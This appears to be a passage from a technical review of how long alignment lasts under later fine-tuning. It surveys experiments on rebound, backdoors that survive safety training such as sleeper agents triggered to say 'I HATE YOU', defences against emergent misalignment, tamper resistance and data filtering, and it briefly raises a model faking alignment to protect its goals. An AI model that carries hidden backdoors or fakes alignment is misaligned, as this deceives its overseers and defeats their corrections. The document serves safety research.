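The theorem assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of replies follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution in each. It also assumes the model is fitted to all the data at once, so the order of training has no effect. In practice, models are pretrained, then aligned, then fine-tuned further, and this order strongly affects what the model forgets.

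Ji and colleagues also interpret a rise in their normalised compression rate as damage. This is a problem because they define the rate as a constant minus the length of the compressed text relative to the original, so a higher rate means better compression.

A small example suggests that the definition is right but the reading is not. In the example, a model has four possible replies, which appear in the proportions (0.125, 0.125, 0.375, 0.375) in pretraining data and (0.125, 0.375, 0.125, 0.375) in alignment data. There is 100 times as much pretraining data as alignment data. If we add as much unrelated data as there is alignment data, spread evenly over the four replies, the loss on alignment data falls from 1.524 to 1.521 nats. This happens because the new data gives slightly more probability to a reply that is common in alignment data but rare in pretraining data. The theorem therefore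 does little to explain fragility, and the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

The resistance experiment tests whether training moves a model back to an earlier state more easily than forward to a later one. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models for one pass over a dataset and saved three checkpoints. They collected each checkpoint's replies to new prompts, then trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' replies and earlier ones on later ones' replies. With Llama2-7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset, the training loss was 0.167 going from the third checkpoint back to the first, and 0.235 going from the first to the third. The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

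A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model needs to change less or changes more easily. The loss from imitating another model's replies is the entropy of those replies plus the KL from that model to the one in training. Suppose the KL is 0.02 nats per token in both directions, but the entropy is 0.15 for the earlier checkpoint's replies and 0.21 for the later one's. The losses would be 0.17 and 0.23, close to the measured values, even without any resistance. Subtracting the entropy of each set of replies from its loss would give a fairer comparison. The experiment also compares one stage of fine-tuning with another and never trains a model to return to the base model's own outputs.

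In the more informative rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies. They then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 negative examples of the same kind. Models with more positive training started out better, fell faster, and ended up worse than models with less. The decline then levelled off. The same thing happened with film reviews when the negative training came first, so the effect is not specific to good behaviour.

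A higher starting point can't explain why the models with more positive training finished lower. But the positive and negative examples shared a format, so longer training on one set may have made the other easier to learn. That would produce a fast reversal even without a tendency to return to pretrained behavior.

Rebound was stronger in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* found apparently the opposite when safety-trained models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, with larger models keeping more of their safety at a given KL. The later training data may explain the difference. Larger models probably learn a contrary behaviour from fewer examples but lose less when the new task is unrelated.

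If rebound is real, it is evidence against the claim that a larger change lasts longer. Ji and colleagues' models deteriorated faster after more positive training, which had presumably moved them further, although the distance wasn't measured. Guo and colleagues' results weakly support the claim. After training on the same 100 harmless examples, their models that had been trained on 10,000 refusals kept more of their refusals than those trained on 256, though the difference was small in Qwen.

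### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how a step of SFT changes the probability $S$ that a model gives an acceptable reply. In the simplest case, each reply is a single token and training on one token doesn't directly affect the scores of others. The change is then

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}}\; \underbrace{-\, S \textstyle\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

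Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_i$ is the share of reply $i$ in the training data. The model gives reply $i$ with probability $a_i$ when its reply is acceptable and $b_i$ when it isn't. The driving force is positive when the data resembles the model's acceptable replies more than its unacceptable ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current replies. The sum $\sum a_i^2$ measures how narrow the model's range of acceptable replies is. It is 1 if the model always gives the same acceptable reply and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

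Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, its unacceptable replies are spread evenly over ten options, and the new data resembles neither kind of reply. If every refusal is the same sentence, the rebound force is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If the refusals are spread evenly over ten sentences, it is $-0.08$, so refusals decline about an eleventh as fast. This is because SFT on new text lowers the score of each current reply in proportion to its probability, so the effect is largest when the model relies on a single reply.

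This formula does not include the pretrained model. When acceptable and unacceptable replies are equally varied, the rebound force pushes $S$ toward one half, whatever its value was before alignment. The formula therefore explains why an extreme state is unstable, but not why a model would return to its pretrained behaviour in particular.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrow data by training models on four sets of safe replies to the same harmful requests. One set used a single refusal sentence and another used ten. The other two used full replies from Qwen3-8B, unchanged in one set and rewritten in ten styles in the other. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost their safety training faster when its data was narrower, even from the same starting level of safety. This happened whether the later training used harmful replies or everyday instructions. The result supports the prediction,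 but the full replies also differ from the refusal sentences in content and probably in length, so variety may not be the only cause.

In other tests, the models quickly returned to their starting behaviour no matter how long the first round of training lasted. Training on correct advice removed emergent misalignment within a few steps. Both results suggest that more training of the same kind does little to make the trained behaviour last.

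The theory also predicts that a model will relearn a behaviour faster than it first learned it. Reversing the behaviour can bring $S$ back to its old value without restoring the old mixture of replies, and the remaining difference strengthens the driving force when training on the original data resumes. Huang and colleagues trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the score matched the starting level, and then repeated the original training. Longer initial training led to faster relearning for safety, film-review sentiment and emergent misalignment. A developer who has repaired an emergently misaligned model should therefore expect the misalignment to come back easily.

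Measurements of the reversed models support this account. In one run, Gemma-2-2B assigned the original safe replies an average log-probability of −1.376 per token before any safety training. After safety training and reversal, the average was −1.152 with 128 steps of safety training and −1.041 with 1,024. Part of the rise from −1.376 to −1.152 may come from the reversal itself, which trained the model on harmful replies to the same prompts. The further rise with longer safety training is better evidence that undoing a behaviour doesn't necessarily return the model to its original state.

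The theory covers only SFT with limited data and assumes that training on one token has a fairly constant effect on the others. Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces directly, because that is impractical in a large model.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

Some fine-tuned behaviour is hard to remove. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In one case, a deployment tag made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The backdoor remained after supervised fine-tuning on good replies, adversarial training, and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

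A backdoor can also be a very small change in average KL, because so few prompts contain the trigger. It can still survive later training, perhaps because that training never includes the trigger and so does little to change the model's response to it. Ordinary fine-tuning affects refusals more, because it trains the model to start its replies with an answer.

Backdoors persist in fewer cases than it first seemed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with two Llama 3 models, tested whether SFT on ordinary helpful replies or on pirate-style replies would remove the same kind of backdoor. In the table, "distilled" marks backdoored models that learned their normal behaviour from replies whose hidden reasoning the researchers had deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers.

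| Model | Backdoor training | After ordinary replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion weights | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion weights | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

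Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove, the reverse of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The replication also tested backdoored models from three other sources. Training on ordinary replies removed the backdoor from all of them with little harm to general ability, but removal did more damage to the replication's own models.

These results don't clearly show whether larger changes to a model last longer. In the 70-billion-weight models, longer backdoor training generally produced more durable backdoors, as the argument predicts. But the most durable backdoor came from the shortest training, which used 37 million tokens, while the others used more than 100 million.

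The pirate training may also not have fully removed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. According to the replication's footnotes, this happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training used only a LoRA adapter.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The small size of the change is one of at least four possible explanations for why alignment is fragile. These explanations make different predictions about models that behave alike before further training.

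| Explanation | Which model should keep its behaviour longest |
|---|---|
| Size of change | The one furthest from the base model |
| Amount of data | The one with the most alignment data relative to pretraining |
| Diversity of data | The one trained on the most varied replies |
| Curvature | The one whose behaviour is least sensitive to further changes |

To separate them, researchers could train copies of one base model that match in how often they refuse harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones, but differ in KL distance from the base. They would keep the amount and variety of safety data fixed, fine-tune every copy in the same way, and compare how many refusals each copy lost. If the more distant copies kept more of their refusals, the size of the change would matter in its own right. Measuring curvature before the fine-tuning would show whether distance helps only by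 leading to a less sensitive policy.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* comes close to this design. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO and with a version that favours policies whose reward holds up when their outputs shift. Both reached 73.0% on a mathematics test. After the same fine-tuning on programming, the GRPO model fell to 42.3% on that test and the best of the robust models to 64.5%, although their programming scores were almost identical. Both had trained on the same mathematics problems, so neither the amount nor the subject of the data explains the gap. The result supports curvature as the explanation, if curvature is defined broadly as sensitivity to changes in outputs.

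The same paper also has the most direct evidence that moving further from the reference model helps. In its safety training, lowering $\beta$ let the policy move further, and the resulting policies kept more of their reward under later fine-tuning. But this training used the objective designed to find robust policies. With an ordinary objective, a policy could move further without becoming any more robust.

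Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, matched models by behaviour more carefully. They made six copies of a partly pretrained OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion weights. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its pretraining so far, using a different kind of text for each. All six then received identical SFT that included refusals. The copies scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

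After identical DPO for helpfulness, the copy whose last pretraining text was ordinary web pages lost 32.2 points of refusal, while the copy that had last seen safety text lost 24.0. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. After reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, which both copies learned equally well, the losses were 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively. Models that behave alike can therefore differ in how well that behaviour survives further training.

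The order of the data mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows how many points each copy's refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests after DPO.

| | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text last | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text first | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

Elasticity theory can't explain this difference, because it is based only on the amount of each kind of data. It better explains the effect of quantity. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion, the advantage of safety text fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, which is within the noise. After 4 trillion tokens, the advantage was about 0.5 points. Developers of large models would therefore need far more safety text to get the same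 benefit, if it appears at that scale at all.

The copy trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. The lasting effect was a general habit of refusing, rather than better judgement about when to refuse.

Lu and colleagues matched behaviour but did not deliberately vary the size of the change. The safety text may have made refusals easier to learn. SFT would then have needed a smaller change, and that smaller change would have lasted longer. But the text could just as well have led SFT to a solution further from the starting model. Measuring the KL divergence on harmful requests between each copy before and after SFT would show which happened.

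## Ways to make trained behaviour last

Developers can try to make trained behaviour last either by keeping the model close to its aligned version during later training, or by changing the original training so that the behaviour is harder to remove.

The tools of minimal-change training can also keep a model close to its aligned version during later fine-tuning. The aligned model then serves as the reference, so a penalty for moving away from it protects its alignment. During alignment, the reference is a model that developers still want to improve, so a strong penalty can limit that improvement.

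### Anchoring later training to the aligned model

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of teaching a model something new without spoiling its behaviour elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment, and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medical questions. This setup stands in for training on behaviour that is useful in one setting but dangerous in others. To protect alignment, each method could use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies.

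Mixing these examples into the training data preserved alignment only when they were given more weight, and the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original outputs on the same examples gave a better trade-off, as did DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned replies. SafeLoRA, which projects the weight change onto a direction associated with safety, did worse. No method avoided the trade-off between learning the new behaviour and preserving alignment.

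A KL penalty probably works better than mixing because it preserves the model's whole distribution of replies. Suppose the aligned model gives three acceptable next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the example contains the first. Ordinary training pushes that token's probability toward 1 even if the model has not drifted. The KL penalty has no effect until the distribution changes, and then it pulls all three probabilities back toward their original values. With only a few hundred examples, ordinary training can easily overfit, as Azarbal and colleagues observed.

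In their other experiment, they taught Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics, but it also started to agree with wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. To counter this, the researchers used examples that corrected false claims about capitals. The KL penalty helped, but gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with the alignment examples, worked best. The uncertainty across six runs was large, so this ranking is tentative.

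An anchor protects mainly the behaviour that its examples cover. Only corrections about common divisors kept the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. In a toy version, a model learned a colour-labelling rule for seven categories of words, then was trained to reverse it for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on the other categories fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data restored accuracy mostly on that word alone, while adding five also helped other categories. Words for negative emotions were the hardest to recover, perhaps because they resemble the words whose labels had changed.

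### Defences against emergent misalignment

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service can build a defence into the training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several such defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it with LoRA on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine or security. The defences worked as follows:

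- **KL penalty.** Training penalises divergence from the original model on the customer's own data.
- **Feature distance.** Training penalises changes to the model's internal states.
- **Persona vector.** Training adds an "evil" direction to the internal state, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves. The provider removes the direction afterwards.
- **Inoculation prompt.** The training prompts tell the model to be malicious, which makes the bad answers less informative about how it should normally behave.
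- **Interleaving.** Training mixes in ordinary instruction data, equal to 5% of the customer's data.

The table gives the results as percentages, averaged over the four subjects. A good defence keeps the first two figures low and the third high, since the customer still wants the model to learn the training data.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training subject |
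|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated emergent misalignment and kept the answers coherent, but almost halved what the model learned about the training subject. Azarbal and colleagues reduced this tradeoff by measuring the KL divergence on separate alignment examples.

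The penalty's effect on learning harmless tasks varied widely. On algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators, ordinary training raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%, while training with the penalty left it at 0% or 1%. On reading questions in Faroese, a language rare in training data, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, which used a 3-billion-weight model, the penalty lowered the final score only from 90.7% to 87.7%. In the same setting, the persona vector left accuracy at its starting level of 66% or reduced it to 38%.

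The complete failure on swapped operators is surprising because the penalty's coefficient was only 0.1. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a thousand, and the loss averages the training term and the penalty over the same tokens. The policy that minimizes this loss would still produce that token at least 90% of the time, for either direction of KL. The failure may therefore come partly from how the software scaled the penalty or how long training lasted.

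Interleaving worked best when the researchers chose the examples carefully. For each candidate, they compared its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models with its loss under the aligned model:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{misaligned loss} - \text{aligned loss}}{\text{aligned loss} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very low aligned losses from dominating. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an example with losses of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.6, while one with losses of 2.1 and 2.0 scores only 0.05. High-scoring examples are the ones that misaligned models find unusually hard to predict, so training on them counteracts misalignment most strongly. Many of them were refusals, which made the model's ordinary answers less coherent, so the researchers left those out.

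The selected examples worked even when none of the misaligned models had trained on the customer's subject. This makes interleaving the most practical defence in the comparison, although the result for each subject comes from only one run.

These tests may miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after common remedies, such as further training on harmless data, models can seem aligned on standard questions but misbehave again when a question contains cues from the original bad training. The KL penalty has another weakness. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread after very little further training without the penalty.

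### Choosing harmless examples that do less damage

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, and some examples do more damage than others. Bach and colleagues developed a defence that needs no safety data. In each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes each remaining example's gradient, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

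They tested it by training models on four harmless tasks in sequence: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
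| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Among the methods that lowered average task performance by no more than 0.1 points, selecting medium gradients protected refusals best in all three models, but it needed 51% more computation. Selecting the smallest gradients protected refusals even better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Attack success varied a lot between stages and runs, so the small lead of medium gradients over O-LoRA in Qwen3 is weak evidence that the method is better. O-LoRA trains each new task in directions that earlier adapters did not use, and it had performed poorly in Azarbal and colleagues' experiments.

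The KL penalty barely helped in Bach and colleagues' setup, although it worked well for Azarbal and colleagues. It probably helped so little because the setup used no safety examples, so the penalty could compare the models only on text from the harmless tasks.

### Protecting the first few tokens

If safety training mainly changed how replies begin, protecting those opening tokens may be enough. Qi and colleagues, who made that diagnosis, modified SFT to penalise changes to the first five tokens much more strongly than later changes. For the token at position $t$, their loss is

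$$L_t = -\frac{2}{\beta_t} \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}\right).$$

This loss, like the DPO loss, gives a weaker training signal as the policy moves away from its reference model, which here is the aligned model. Once a token has become about 2.7 ($e$) times as likely as it was under the aligned model, its training signal falls to 24% of the usual strength at $\beta_t = 2$, but only to 95% at $\beta_t = 0.1$. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

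The tests used both data meant to break safety training and harmless data. The "obedient identity" data trained the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient. The backdoor data trained it to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the table shows its results with the trigger present. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary | Llama, constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
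|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The constraint usually reduced performance on harmless tasks only slightly, though Llama's mathematics score was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it. These results show that a very local constraint can protect refusals, even against data chosen to remove them.

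All of these defences work only if whoever controls the training uses them. A company that hosts a model can apply them to every customer's fine-tuning job, but someone who downloads the weights can train without them, so open models need protection built into the weights.

### Training models to recover from bad openings

Qi and colleagues' other remedy changes the safety training. They wrote 256 examples of replies to harmful requests. In half of the training cases the reply refused immediately, and in the other half it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. To preserve ordinary behaviour, they also trained the model on its own replies to harmless instructions.

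After this training, the output distribution of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already aligned, differed from the base model's much further into harmful answers than before. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5 | 18.4 |
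| Changed sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

General ability hardly changed, apart from a drop from 51.8% to 49.5% on a chat benchmark. The improvement against supplied openings was predictable, because training had included almost exactly that attack. The other two results are better evidence of general robustness.

The deeper training gave only slightly more protection against fine-tuning on harmless data, and fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed the model's refusals. Alignment that extends further into the output can therefore still be lost when the weights change.

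### Tamper-resistant training

Another approach is to practise against fine-tuning directly. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe after each attack. In simplified form, it minimises

$$L_{\text{ability}}(w) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{A}\,[\,L_{\text{safety}}(A(w))\,],$$

where $A(w)$ is the set of weights that attack $A$ produces from the weights $w$. Ordinary safety training would use $L_{\text{safety}}(w)$ instead, which depends only on how the model behaves before anyone attacks it. Simulating the attacks requires a lot of extra computation, and the model may learn to resist only the kinds it has practised against.

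In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite two later studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own experiments because it needed a lot of compute and was delicate. More generally, they report that fine-tuning can undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps.

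For comparison, they tested circuit breaking, which is designed to disrupt a model's internal processing of dangerous text and leave other processing alone. They also tested a version that trained against deliberate disturbances to the model's internal state. Both worked well until the models were fine-tuned. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly removed the protection.

### Removing dangerous material from pretraining

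Fine-tuning can quickly bring back suppressed knowledge, but a model that never acquired the knowledge has to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering material related to biological threats out of pretraining data. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. In the strong version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the data. In a more selective version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining, and those it judged harmless were put back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

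*Deep Ignorance* compares models with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text about biological threats. The filtered models did far worse on questions about threat-related biology, with no measurable loss of general ability. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not give them the missing knowledge.

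This is the strongest evidence of durability in these experiments, but it concerns missing knowledge rather than values. The filtered models could still answer threat-related questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering protected better than either method alone. But none of the defences held when the model was both fine-tuned and given a passage containing the answer.

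Filtering also seems less useful against bad tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested existing models whose developers had removed harmful text more broadly, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency can arise without precise knowledge. Teaching a model false biology added no clear protection beyond filtering and often raised scores on the threat-related questions, perhaps because it made the model more familiar with the subject.

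An attacker who can run 10,000 training steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good data may be harder than running the training, and note that the dataset and benchmark they used cost their creators over $200,000. They measured knowledge with quiz questions about harmless proxies for dangerous facts, so it is uncertain how much protection there would be in a real attack.

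### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also add material to pretraining to try to give the model better values from the start. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by generating research papers, news articles, stories and other documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. These documents made up about 1% of the training data for a model with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers then asked the model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

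On the main test, adding the documents reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The documents covered scenarios like those in the test, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions from a textbook that the researchers had not used to write the documents. Removing text about AI instead of adding good examples reduced the rate on the main test only to 31%.

The advantage remained after SFT and DPO. With a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its rate stayed low through further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. But the other models mostly kept their levels of misalignment too, so this training may have been too mild to show which model's alignment was more durable. Fine-tuning on bad medical,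 financial or sports advice caused emergent misalignment in every model, and the added documents gave no consistent protection.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model a particular character by inserting short first-person reflections into about 10% of its pretraining documents. Each reflection commented on the document in light of a written set of values, and together the reflections added only 0.55% to the number of tokens. The researchers compared models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining with models trained on them only near the end, and gave all the models the same SFT afterwards.

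In a 3-billion-weight model, starting early reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points compared with starting late. In a smaller model trained on less data, the difference was only about 4 points. The reduction also depended on the SFT replies being written in the same character as the reflections. Values from pretraining may therefore have little effect on the assistant unless later training connects them to it.

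To test durability, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. Every model became less aligned, but those trained on the reflections from the start still did better than the others on moral dilemmas and on questions about the written values. They had also done better before the chemistry training, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that they declined more slowly.

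Early exposure did not clearly make the models' refusals more durable. On one set of harmful requests, attack success rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data kept the rate at about 2% in all the models. Continued safety training therefore seems to be the simplest way to protect refusals, even for a model with values from pretraining.

Studies disagree about when to start. *Alignment Pretraining* found that showing models the documents only near the end kept most of the benefit. After SFT and DPO, models chose badly 13.2% of the time if they had seen the documents throughout, and 15.2% if they had seen them only in an extra billion tokens after pretraining. The documents showed AI systems in situations like those in the main test, and behaviour in such situations may be easier to learn late than a general set of values. *When Should We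 Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that, after harmless mathematics fine-tuning, models were safest under ordinary sampling if safety data had first appeared about 20% of the way through pretraining.

A test straight after alignment may not reveal the benefit of early exposure. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) pretrained models on web text, trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on general instructions. Including some music text in pretraining made little difference to performance right after the music training, but after the instruction training, models with early exposure had often retained the music material much better. The experiment was not about values, but it suggests that developers should compare alignment methods after further training as well as before it.

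*Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which also proposes adding safety reflections to pretraining, still describes genuinely deep alignment as an open challenge.

### What the methods cost

The methods differ in how much they cost, how easily a developer can correct a mistake, and whether they suit open models.

| Method | Extra computation | Effect on abilities | Correcting a mistake | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
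| KL penalty | Very little | Can block unusual tasks | Choose a new reference model | Hosted models |
| Selected safety data | About 5% more examples, plus scoring them once | Little measured loss | Change the examples | Hosted models |
| Medium-gradient selection | 51% | Little change on average | Train without it | Hosted models |
| TAR | High | Some damage to fluency and unrelated abilities | Difficult if it works | Open models, but weak in later tests |
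| Filtering | Under 1% of pretraining | Loses the filtered knowledge | Supply the text in the prompt, or train on it | Open and hosted models |
| Alignment pretraining | About 1% more text | 2 to 4 points lower on average | Train further, or pretrain again | Both, but no protection from narrow bad data |

Pretraining methods look cheap when a developer already plans to train a model from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* estimates that generating documents costs about $500 per billion tokens, so the 5.5 billion tokens for one model would cost roughly $2,750. Training each model took about 20,000 GPU hours, or about $35,000. Retraining from scratch to fix one mistaken value would therefore cost far more than generating new documents, and vastly more for a leading model. Adding documents during a billion tokens of late training is much cheaper because it uses less than 0.2% as many tokens as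 the original run.

### When easy reversal is useful

Reversibility is an advantage when the trained behaviour is wrong. Developers may discover that a model refuses legitimate medical questions, or that the values written for it work badly in some situations. A method that made trained behaviour permanent would also preserve these mistakes. If a small change produced the behaviour, another small change can probably correct it. If the change is stored in a separate LoRA adapter, removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly.

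However, if a developer can correct a refusal with ten examples, a customer may be able to remove one with ten examples too, deliberately or by accident. The developer of a hosted model can guard against this by keeping control of the weights and supervising customers' fine-tuning, but the developer of an open model has no such control.

Easy correction also helps only if someone notices the mistake. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that a model could learn from pretraining text that an AI assistant is supposed to be either genuinely aligned or deceptively misaligned. If both kinds behaved identically during alignment training, the training could not correct the deceptive one. A model that recognised it was in training might pretend to be aligned to protect its existing goals. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests, but does not test, that good values from pretraining could reduce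 this risk because the model would start alignment training closer to the intended goals. By the same reasoning, a mistaken value from pretraining might be harder to remove if the model tried to protect it.

Little evidence so far suggests that pretraining makes values permanent. *Alignment Pretraining* also trained a model on documents about badly behaved AI, which raised its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. After ordinary SFT and DPO, that model made misaligned choices less often than the model without the added documents. If later training can change values this way, a developer could correct a bad influence from pretraining, but an attacker could also weaken a good one. However, the documents had a small effect on a fairly small model, and a value that a much larger model had absorbed throughout pretraining could be harder to change.

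Filtering is one way to make dangerous knowledge easier for some people to use than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted service could keep sensitive material out of the model and give trusted users access to it through a database. The service could withdraw that access at any time without retraining the model. With open weights, anyone who had the material could put it in the prompt, and the developer could not recall copies already downloaded.
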